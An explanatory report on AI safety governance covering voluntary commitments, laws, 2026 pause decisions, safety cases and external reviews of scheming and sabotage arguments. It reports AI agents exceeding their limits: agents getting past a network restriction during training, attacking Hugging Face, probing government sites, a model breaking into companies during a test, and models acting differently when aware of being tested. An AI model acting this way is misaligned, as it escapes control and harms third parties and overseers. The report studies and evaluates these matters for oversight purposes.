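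In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

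A zero on an indicator meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, not that the company had broken a promise. This distinction matters most for the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, because companies have good reason to keep some of their defences secret. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. The paper gives the average score for it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores it describes average 17%.

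High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that produce neither got full marks. The eight companies to which the commitment applied averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they have a commercial reason to do that anyway.

The commitments were difficult to score, mainly because their wording left unclear what counts as, for example, "empowering trust and safety teams". Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. About half of the final answers were positive, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

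The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices. If so, the first group's higher scores are weak evidence that signing led companies to do more.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

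Checking whether a company has published a safety framework is easy. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported shortly after the February 2025 deadline that ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F, and the best grade was B-. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework.

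Keeping a promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models would reduce risk far more than publishing a safety framework, but counting published frameworks doesn't show whether companies keep that promise. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, tests its own models and judges its own safeguards, so outsiders may never learn that it has exceeded a threshold. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends outside reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks.

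Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy limited the company's reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that staff had written a report on a model's capabilities before its release, but would not assess whether the report was right.

### Estimating effect

Researchers can estimate a law's effect by comparing companies it covers with companies it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. If the covered companies improve by 10 points on some measure and the others by 7, the estimated effect is 3 points. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount.

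Frontier AI companies offer few good comparison groups for measuring a law's effect. The leading American developers face California's law and also sell in the EU. When a developer changes how it trains a model for one market, the change usually reaches every market, so the law affects the comparison group too. Chinese developers differ from American ones in too many other ways to be a good comparison. Companies may also change their practices before a law takes effect, which makes the law's effect look smaller in a before-and-after comparison.

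Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks. In a rough comparison using Zhu's data, a reader couldn't use the company's account to identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before that date, or 67% of those in five revisions after it. That 7-point difference is within the margin of error, which would be about 10 points even if every change were independent of the others.

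The two periods also cover different sets of companies, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Zhu doesn't claim a causal effect, and the data wouldn't support that claim.

Harm is even harder to use as the outcome because serious incidents are rare. Suppose the companies under a law together have 12 serious incidents a year, and the law prevents a quarter of them. If incidents occur independently, researchers would need about 18 years of records from before the law and another 18 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. As with misuse reports, the published count can also mislead, because a reporting duty may increase disclosures while the real number of incidents falls.

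Stronger evidence is possible in industries with many similar firms. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

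That experiment showed that a rule changed behaviour and that pollution fell as a result. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, too few to repeat it, but a regulator could randomly choose which models or commitments get a closer audit and compare their outcomes with the rest.

### Four decisions in 2026

Because there are so few companies to compare, the circumstances of individual decisions are some of the best evidence of whether commitments constrain companies. A written policy is a good explanation for a decision if the policy's trigger had occurred and the company did what the policy prescribed. An incident is a good explanation if the decision came soon afterwards and addressed what had failed. Commercial interest is a more likely explanation if the decision required little sacrifice or helped the company compete, and public pressure is more likely if the company acted only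 after outsiders knew about the problem.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, and competition best explains the decision. Anthropic argued against careful developers stopping alone. That argument could be a sincere judgement about risk or a commercial one, and the decision doesn't show which, because both would lead the company to drop the pledge. Anthropic had already weakened the pledge. Collman and colleagues point out that an earlier revision removed a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause.

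GovAI reported that the old policy had also given the company a reason not to declare that higher thresholds had been reached. Anthropic explained the new version at length, but Zhu found that readers couldn't identify 58 of the new version's 86 material changes from the explanation.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

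On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The announcement came four weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Alongside the pause, OpenAI changed its monitoring and containment, both of which had failed in July.

OpenAI's written policy is a plausible rival explanation. Earlier in August, the company had said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, at which its framework requires safeguards during development. The incident still seems more important, because OpenAI decided at the same time that the framework itself needed rewriting. Public pressure may also have contributed, since the attack had been public since July.

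On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, and would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts an incident prompted the decision, but public pressure is a more plausible factor in the AP's account, because the pause came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure about the government sites. Commercial interest is a weak explanation for such a broad pause, at least in the short run, because OpenAI makes its money from its latest models.

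The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the decision that looks most like a policy working as intended, because OpenAI's framework makes release depend on sufficient safeguards and a pre-release test found a fault. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product and could expose its maker to lawsuits, so OpenAI would also have had a commercial reason to shelve it.

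The shelving also kept models of this kind off the market only briefly, since OpenAI had public versions of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. Whether the delay reduced risk depends on whether OpenAI fixed the fault in the meantime. The best evidence of that would be both models' results on the same internal tests.

The companies' written pledges would have been a poor guide to what they did in 2026. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but in November it delayed training its next model even though no rule required it to. In July, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause but that no company had committed to move first. Within five months, both companies had slowed some of their work without waiting for a joint agreement. Incidents explain OpenAI's training pauses better than its policy does. This is a serious weakness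 in a safety mechanism, because a pause that starts only after something has gone wrong can't prevent a catastrophe that comes without a smaller incident first.

### What the laws compel, and who checks

Laws can impose duties that a company can't withdraw on its own. They differ in whether they require a safer model, a published document or an inspection.

| Measure | What it requires | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
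|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission's AI Office | Enforcement powers in effect since August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Large developers must publish a safety framework and justify material changes within 30 days | The state attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
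| Illinois's audit requirement | Annual audits | Auditors | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Nothing legally binding; signatories promise internal controls and audits | An external auditor hired by each company, and a committee of its board | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |

The EU has the strongest powers of the four. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers let the regulator check whether a safeguard works, in addition to whether the company has described it. Whether the powers reduce risk will depend on how often the office uses them, and four months is too short to judge.

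The EU can also impose much larger fines than California. Its maximum is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California's is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million. If that company saw a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine for one violation would be up to $60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California. Damage to its reputation could cost it more than either fine.

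California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, although SaferAI notes that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The risk of fines could encourage companies to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break. Zhu's figures don't show that happening so far. Weakened, removed or relocated commitments made up 78% of the changes to existing ones before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. However, the figures cover only six revisions from each period, and the two groups come from different sets of companies.

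Both regimes also include rules meant to make revisions visible. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must record how and why each update changed the framework, and send the updated framework to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that a general explanation can satisfy these rules without identifying each change, and proposes that developers list every changed commitment and whether it became stronger or weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but not of the one that removed the pause pledge.

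The White House accord relies on companies to police themselves. It is a one-page voluntary document that six companies signed on 29 September, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord covers internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, a team to make sure those controls work, and outside checks.

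Dates were added to the accord on 3 December, when officials met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

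These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, but hiring an auditor is only a first step. Each company will hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. To judge the accord's effect, outsiders would need to know what the auditors found, what the companies changed afterward, and which of those changes they had already planned.

Researchers have a better chance of measuring the effect of audits in Illinois, because audits there don't begin until 2028 and researchers can use 2027 to record how companies behave without them. They could measure how long safeguards stay broken before the developer notices, and how often an outsider notices first. If nobody collects those figures before the first audit, later studies will have no reliable baseline.

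## Safety cases and their record

Laws and policies can require a developer to test its safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether the red-team results, forecasts and incident records together justify a release. In several industries, developers set out that judgement in a *safety case*, which combines the evidence into one argument.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "novices can't get past this filter". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a report that ten testers tried and failed. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here it would be that the testers were at least as able as novices and tried at least as hard. Others can check that reason only if the developer states it.

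### One branch of a misuse case

Clymer and colleagues wrote a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set limit. They split this claim into smaller ones until each was specific enough to support with evidence. The table follows one branch down. Each claim in the left column depends on everything in the row beneath it.

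| Claim on this branch | Other claims needed at the same level |
|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't raise risk above the limit | None |
| On one named pathway, risk stays below the limit while the safeguards and procedures are in place | No other pathway adds serious risk; the safeguards stay in place |
| The safeguard tests give an upper bound on the risk one month ahead | The developer corrects problems within a month; the bound is below the limit |
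| The main red-team test is conservative | The test of account bans is conservative; so is the uplift model; so is the forecast of what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail |
| The testers are more able, on average, than the likely attackers, and have the resources and motivation to succeed | The test requests are representative; the tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones; the model behaves in tests as it does in use |

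The evidence for the lowest claim is how the developer recruits, pays and informs its testers. Each higher claim builds on the one below it. If able, motivated testers need four weeks to get past the safeguards, a typical novice should need at least as long. Using four weeks in the uplift model therefore overstates how often novices succeed and gives an upper bound on the risk. If that bound stays below the limit for the coming month, and the developer can fix any new weakness within a month, the risk should never cross the limit.

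### When one claim is false

If the attackers are more skilled than the testers and need only half a week, the developer is at more than twice its limit without knowing it, as in the worked example of the uplift model. The conclusion is then false even if every other claim in the table is true and the calculation has no errors.

The claim that the safeguards stay in place has already failed in practice. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's own procedures and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms because of an internal setting. If Anthropic had written a safety case of this kind for those platforms, its red-team results would have been accurate but would have applied to filters that weren't running.

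The claim that the developer corrects problems within a month rests on a written policy. OpenAI's staff received an alert about their escaping agents in June and let the test continue, so a policy is weak evidence of what people will do. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release. A record of timed drills would support the claim much better than a written policy does.

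The table contains eleven claims that it doesn't break down further. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all eleven are true is 0.95^11, or about 57%. A developer that wanted 95% confidence in all eleven together would need about 99.5% in each. The conclusion can still be true when a claim is false, for example if another estimate was very cautious, so 57% is a minimum for the conclusion's probability. But the claims' independence is also doubtful, because the case relies on expert judgement in seven places, and a mistake that the experts share could undermine several claims at once.

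### Defeaters

A developer can strengthen a safety case by adding evidence for its claims or by removing reasons to doubt them. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed the second approach and called it *eliminative argumentation*. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its support insufficient. It can concern the claim, the evidence, or the link between them. The following invented examples concern the claim that testers are more capable than the likely attackers.

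| What the defeater concerns | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Experts share a finished bypass, so novices no longer need skill | Let testers search for and buy shared bypasses |
| The evidence | The testers earned their credentials on much weaker safeguards | Check that they can defeat a recent system with known flaws |
| The link | The testers were skilled but had no reason to keep trying | Pay a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate |

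A hundred more failed attempts by the same testers would add evidence and leave all three doubts standing.

Some defeaters are hard to remove directly. For example, if a pathway offers many routes to harm, no list of test requests will cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing test tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. An attacker who can't get help with those tasks probably can't get help with harder or more obviously dangerous ones.

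Counting removed defeaters is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a safety case has ten independent defeaters (reasons it might be wrong), nine with a 1% chance of being true and one with a 20% chance. Removing the nine unlikely ones eliminates 90% of the defeaters but lowers the chance that at least one is true only from about 27% to 20%. The count also leaves out defeaters that nobody has thought of.

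A defeater can return after a developer has dealt with it. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues dismissed the worry that a model might behave well only in tests, partly because language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. An outside evaluator has since declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. A developer that reused the 2025 argument today would be relying on what seemed true of older models.

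### The Nimrod safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil and gas followed in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims and evidence as a diagram.

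The best-known failure involved one of those aircraft types, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

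The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published his Nimrod Review in 2009. The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers, and he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in an extract reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. When BAE Systems finished its work, it had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

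Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for problems, and the work became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". The flight record was also weak statistical evidence of safety. Even if the fleet had gone 30 years without a fire of this kind, by the 3/n rule that would still be consistent with a rate as high as one every ten years.

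### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the problems with safety cases come partly from the task of showing that a system is safe. People given that task will look for evidence that the system is safe and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Engineers already try to build safe systems and believe they have succeeded, so a safety team adds something by trying to show how the system could cause harm.

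Feakins and colleagues report a similar objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' judgement and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. The objection is stronger for AI than for aircraft. AI developers choose many of their own tests and can easily run new ones, so a team that needs a passing result can often find a test that gives one.

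Defenders reply that Leveson describes a badly made safety case. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiries into Piper Alpha and the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, wrote that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*). Feakins and colleagues say that in good practice, engineers list the hazards, try to eliminate or reduce each one, and then write the argument from that work. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a guide with one appendix on common problems with safety cases and another on the Nimrod safety case.

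This reply is correct but incomplete, because a method that works only when people use it well needs safeguards against people who don't. Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry audience that whether building a safety case is tedious or rewarding depends on attitude. A regulator can't compel a good attitude, but it can require safety case authors to publish the defeaters they considered and identify those they couldn't remove, which gives critics something specific to check.

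Another protection is to have a second team argue that the system is dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for AI, recommends that reviewers read such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history doesn't show whether a second team would find errors that the first missed. The proposal answers Leveson's objection more directly than advice to write better safety cases, provided the second team has equal access to the evidence and some reward for finding faults.

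### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for using them, but acknowledges that empirical evidence of their efficacy is scarce and hard to produce. It also reports that practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners know their industries well, but they rarely see what would have happened without a safety case.

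Serious accidents are too rare for simple comparisons of accident rates to show whether safety cases work, and governments tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with other changes. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies had strong reasons to replace dangerous equipment. Any later fall in accidents could be due to those changes or to chance, since a more normal year usually follows an exceptionally bad one. Safety cases were also already compulsory on Britain's railways when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, killing 31 people.

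The Nimrod can be used to argue for or against safety cases. The aircraft had a safety case and still burned. However, Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a properly made one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is an informed judgement about one counterfactual, but he already knew where the fire had started, while the engineers would have had to find that risk among many others.

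Testing Leveson's objection directly would be much easier than studying accidents. Researchers could plant several faults in a technical file, give the file to many teams, randomly assign half the teams to argue that the system is safe and half to argue that it is dangerous, and count the faults each group reports. A difference would show how the task affects what people notice, but not how many accidents either approach prevents.

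### AI safety cases and older practice

In their March 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. Their main criticism is that AI safety cases start too late. Aerospace engineers base their argument that an engine is safe on decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as those for bird strikes are only one part of it. AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem.

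Starting before the model is trained lets a developer consider more safeguards. A team worried about a model's knowledge of biological weapons could first consider removing some of the relevant material from the training data, which is no longer possible once the model is finished. It would then train the model to refuse, and finally add filters for the requests that still get through. Someone with the authority to do so would have to accept the remaining risk.

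Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. They question another proposal that treats a company's safety culture as relevant only to less capable models. A careful organisation seems even more important when a model is highly capable and nobody fully understands it.

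Part of the criticism doesn't apply to the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, in which the developer keeps testing throughout the deployment and restricts access if the risk approaches the limit. But the case starts from a trained assistant, and several of its claims are supported only by the words "expert assessment". As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. It addresses two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. They take the evidence from existing research, so the sketch illustrates a structure but doesn't establish that any model is safe.

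How much AI developers should copy from older industries depends on how similar the systems are. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. When a company builds a product on another firm's model, that firm may also change the model without notice, which can invalidate a safety case. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from older industries may not work for AI.

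Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in older industries, and lose that justification if they drop those industries' methods. The logic is sound, but the evidence for that success is thin, so following the older methods closely wouldn't by itself show that a model's risk is lower. The recommendation to start the safety case before training is better justified, because developers still have options then that they lose later.

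### Whether companies can make strong cases

The 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues lists four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing one, that controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers vouch for the system. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops being available as models improve.

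Some AI safety researchers therefore doubt that companies will produce *high-assurance* safety cases for systems that outperform human experts. Such a case would have to convince an auditor that the chance of catastrophe is well below 1%. If these systems arrive within a few years, a company would need to protect its models from theft by the most capable states and rule out *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims while it pursues them. Suppose the acceptable chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, and good test results still leave a 4% chance that the model is scheming and would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The developer then needs evidence that its controls would stop a scheming model at least seven times out of eight. Planted examples of scheming can supply some of that evidence, but real scheming may be harder to catch.

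A company that couldn't make a safety case would have to stop, possibly for years, while its competitors continued. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause suggests that few companies would stop alone. Sceptics conclude that researchers should prioritise evidence of danger that would change a company's decision over tests that matter only if the result is reassuring.

Supporters can accept most of this and still want companies to attempt safety cases. Writing down the claims is useful even if the case fails, because it shows which ones lack good evidence. In the misuse example, it would show that nobody had rehearsed the one-month response. A regulator also learns more from a failed attempt than from a set of favourable test scores. Safety cases are already feasible for narrow risks, such as novices misusing a model through a known pathway, because a developer can measure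 how long it takes to evade the safeguards. They are far less convincing for scheming, where a low risk estimate would depend mostly on the prior beliefs of whoever wrote the case. If a company presents a weak case as a strong one, people could also end up more confident than if it had published nothing.

### OpenAI's position

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents got past a network restriction during training, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI writes that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous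 for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include removing tasks that reward cheating, using partly trained models to attack the company's own containment, keeping transcripts that agents can't alter, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. Several of these measures address what went wrong before the attack on Hugging Face. A safety case would also need an argument that these safeguards together keep the risk of a particular run below a stated limit.

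The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to begin during development and continue until the system is retired, so the guidelines meet part of their demand. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the measures would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

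By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. These tests give it new evidence for one of the claims that a safety case for training needs. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both groups are part of the organisation whose models they judge.

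## External review of safety arguments

*External review* is an assessment of a developer's safety argument by people outside the developer. Most safety cases are written by the developer's own staff, and internal reviewers, such as OpenAI's, also judge models that their own organisation built. These insiders tend to believe in the system they helped to make, and their employer earns money if the case succeeds. External review removes some of these biases, but outside reviewers usually know less about the system than insiders do, and they may depend on the developer for everything they see.

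### The argument under review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an external review in enough detail for others to repeat it. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They examined a safety case, published in 2025, in which Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities to cause severe harm by scheming.

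According to DeepMind, a model could do this only if it could evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans (stealth) and knew what it was and how people use and monitor it (situational awareness). DeepMind uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, so the company doesn't have to show that the model's aims are good, which would be harder.

Good test results can't make up for a mistake about what severe harm requires. Suppose the stealth tests and the awareness tests are each 90% likely to be right, independently. The argument needs at least one of them to be right, and the chance of that is 99%. But if there is only a 70% chance that severe harm requires both abilities, the whole argument has about a 69% chance of holding, and perfect tests would raise that by less than one percentage point.

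### From purpose to counter-case

The reviewers first tried to determine which decision the safety case supported, but they couldn't. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 purposes DeepMind might have had, from justifying a deployment to heading off regulation. The scope was also unclear, because DeepMind's headline claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its text discusses only harm through scheming.

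Next, the reviewers had to define the property that DeepMind claimed for its model. DeepMind hadn't specified how much harm counts as severe, and without a definition nobody can tell whether a counter-example counts. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

They then drew up their own model of the system and its setting. It has 11 components, including the people who set tasks and approve work, the software that assembles the language model's instructions, its memory and tools, and the monitors and logs. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself. The others can supply what it lacks. For example, the instructions may describe a situation that the language model couldn't work out on its own. The setting was "internal deployment", which might mean DeepMind alone or all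 of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also traced risk pathways themselves, so that DeepMind's list wouldn't limit what they considered. Some of these pathways require neither stealth nor awareness. For example, staff might give a model more access than its task needs, or rely on it until they no longer understand the systems they oversee. The reviewers also gave the example of a safety test in a badly isolated environment. In May, the month after they finished the paper, a Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside firm's security test. Nobody has reported harm large enough to meet the reviewers' definition, but the incident shows why a safety case that rests on stealth tests can miss an important pathway.

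Two reviewers looked for defeaters by each going through one branch of the argument claim by claim, then criticising the other's work. The published list contains 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already acknowledged, such as the possibility that a model acts too fast for human overseers. DeepMind still considered its case sound for the near future, but the reviewers considered it incomplete because DeepMind didn't estimate how likely each defeater was or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

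They weighed the evidence by asking whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the aware behaviour that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
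| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The awareness tests provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the 11 check whether the model realises that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose a model without the ability is three times as likely to fail a test as a model that has it. Eleven independent failures would favour the claim of inability by 3^11, or about 177,000 to one, but three would favour it by only 27 to one. The reviewers published no ratios of this kind because they considered the inputs too subjective. The two who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to examine it from several angles, but they didn't find the results directly useful.

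Finally, the team wrote three *counter-cases*, arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will occur. One concerned the tests. According to the reviewers, safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. In another, the team argued that DeepMind had neither described its human oversight nor shown that it works. In the last, they argued that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as how it controls updates after the tests.

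### Two software failures

DeepMind bases its stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It assumes that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, and infers that a model under the same oversight would need the same skill. DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for this assumption, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

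A search for counter-examples found two clear ones. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost the UK alone more than $2 billion. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, an ordinary change reached an important system without any stealth, and the usual checks didn't stop it.

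CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could object that both failures were accidents, whereas its case concerns deliberate sabotage, but this objection has limited force because a model that wanted to cause damage would only need to get one change past the same checks. The two examples show that ordinary oversight can fail, but they don't show how often, which a decision to deploy depends on.

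### What limited contact cost

DeepMind clarified its headline claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers had to produce material that a developer could have supplied, such as the system model, the pathways and an assessment of how critical the system was. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early for its unclear scope and asked for the missing documents. They might then have used most of the four person-months to examine the evidence.

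The reviewers may also have judged the case by the wrong standard. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, but DeepMind may have written the case only as a research exercise. If so, their findings show what a deployment case would need to add, but not that DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro on weak grounds. The reviewers praise DeepMind for setting out its argument and releasing its tests, which few developers have done as clearly.

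The six reviewers noticed many of the main concerns when they first read the paper separately, especially those with experience of AI and safety engineering. Experienced reviewers might therefore find many of a safety case's faults in a few days, and longer work could be reserved for cases that pass this first review. The team considers the whole exercise valuable, but no second team used another method for comparison, and the team reports no decision at DeepMind that changed as a result.

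### Reviews with access to the developer's files

METR, the non-profit that later investigated OpenAI's agents, has had much more access to Anthropic. It has reviewed three of the company's risk arguments. Two concern *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. The third concerns *automated R&D*, in which a model takes over scientific research and speeds up dangerous progress.

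| Argument reviewed | Non-public material METR saw | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Full report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview to check them | Risk is very low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible |
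| Automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models (May 2026) | Survey questions, monitoring results, another internal review | Risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish it |

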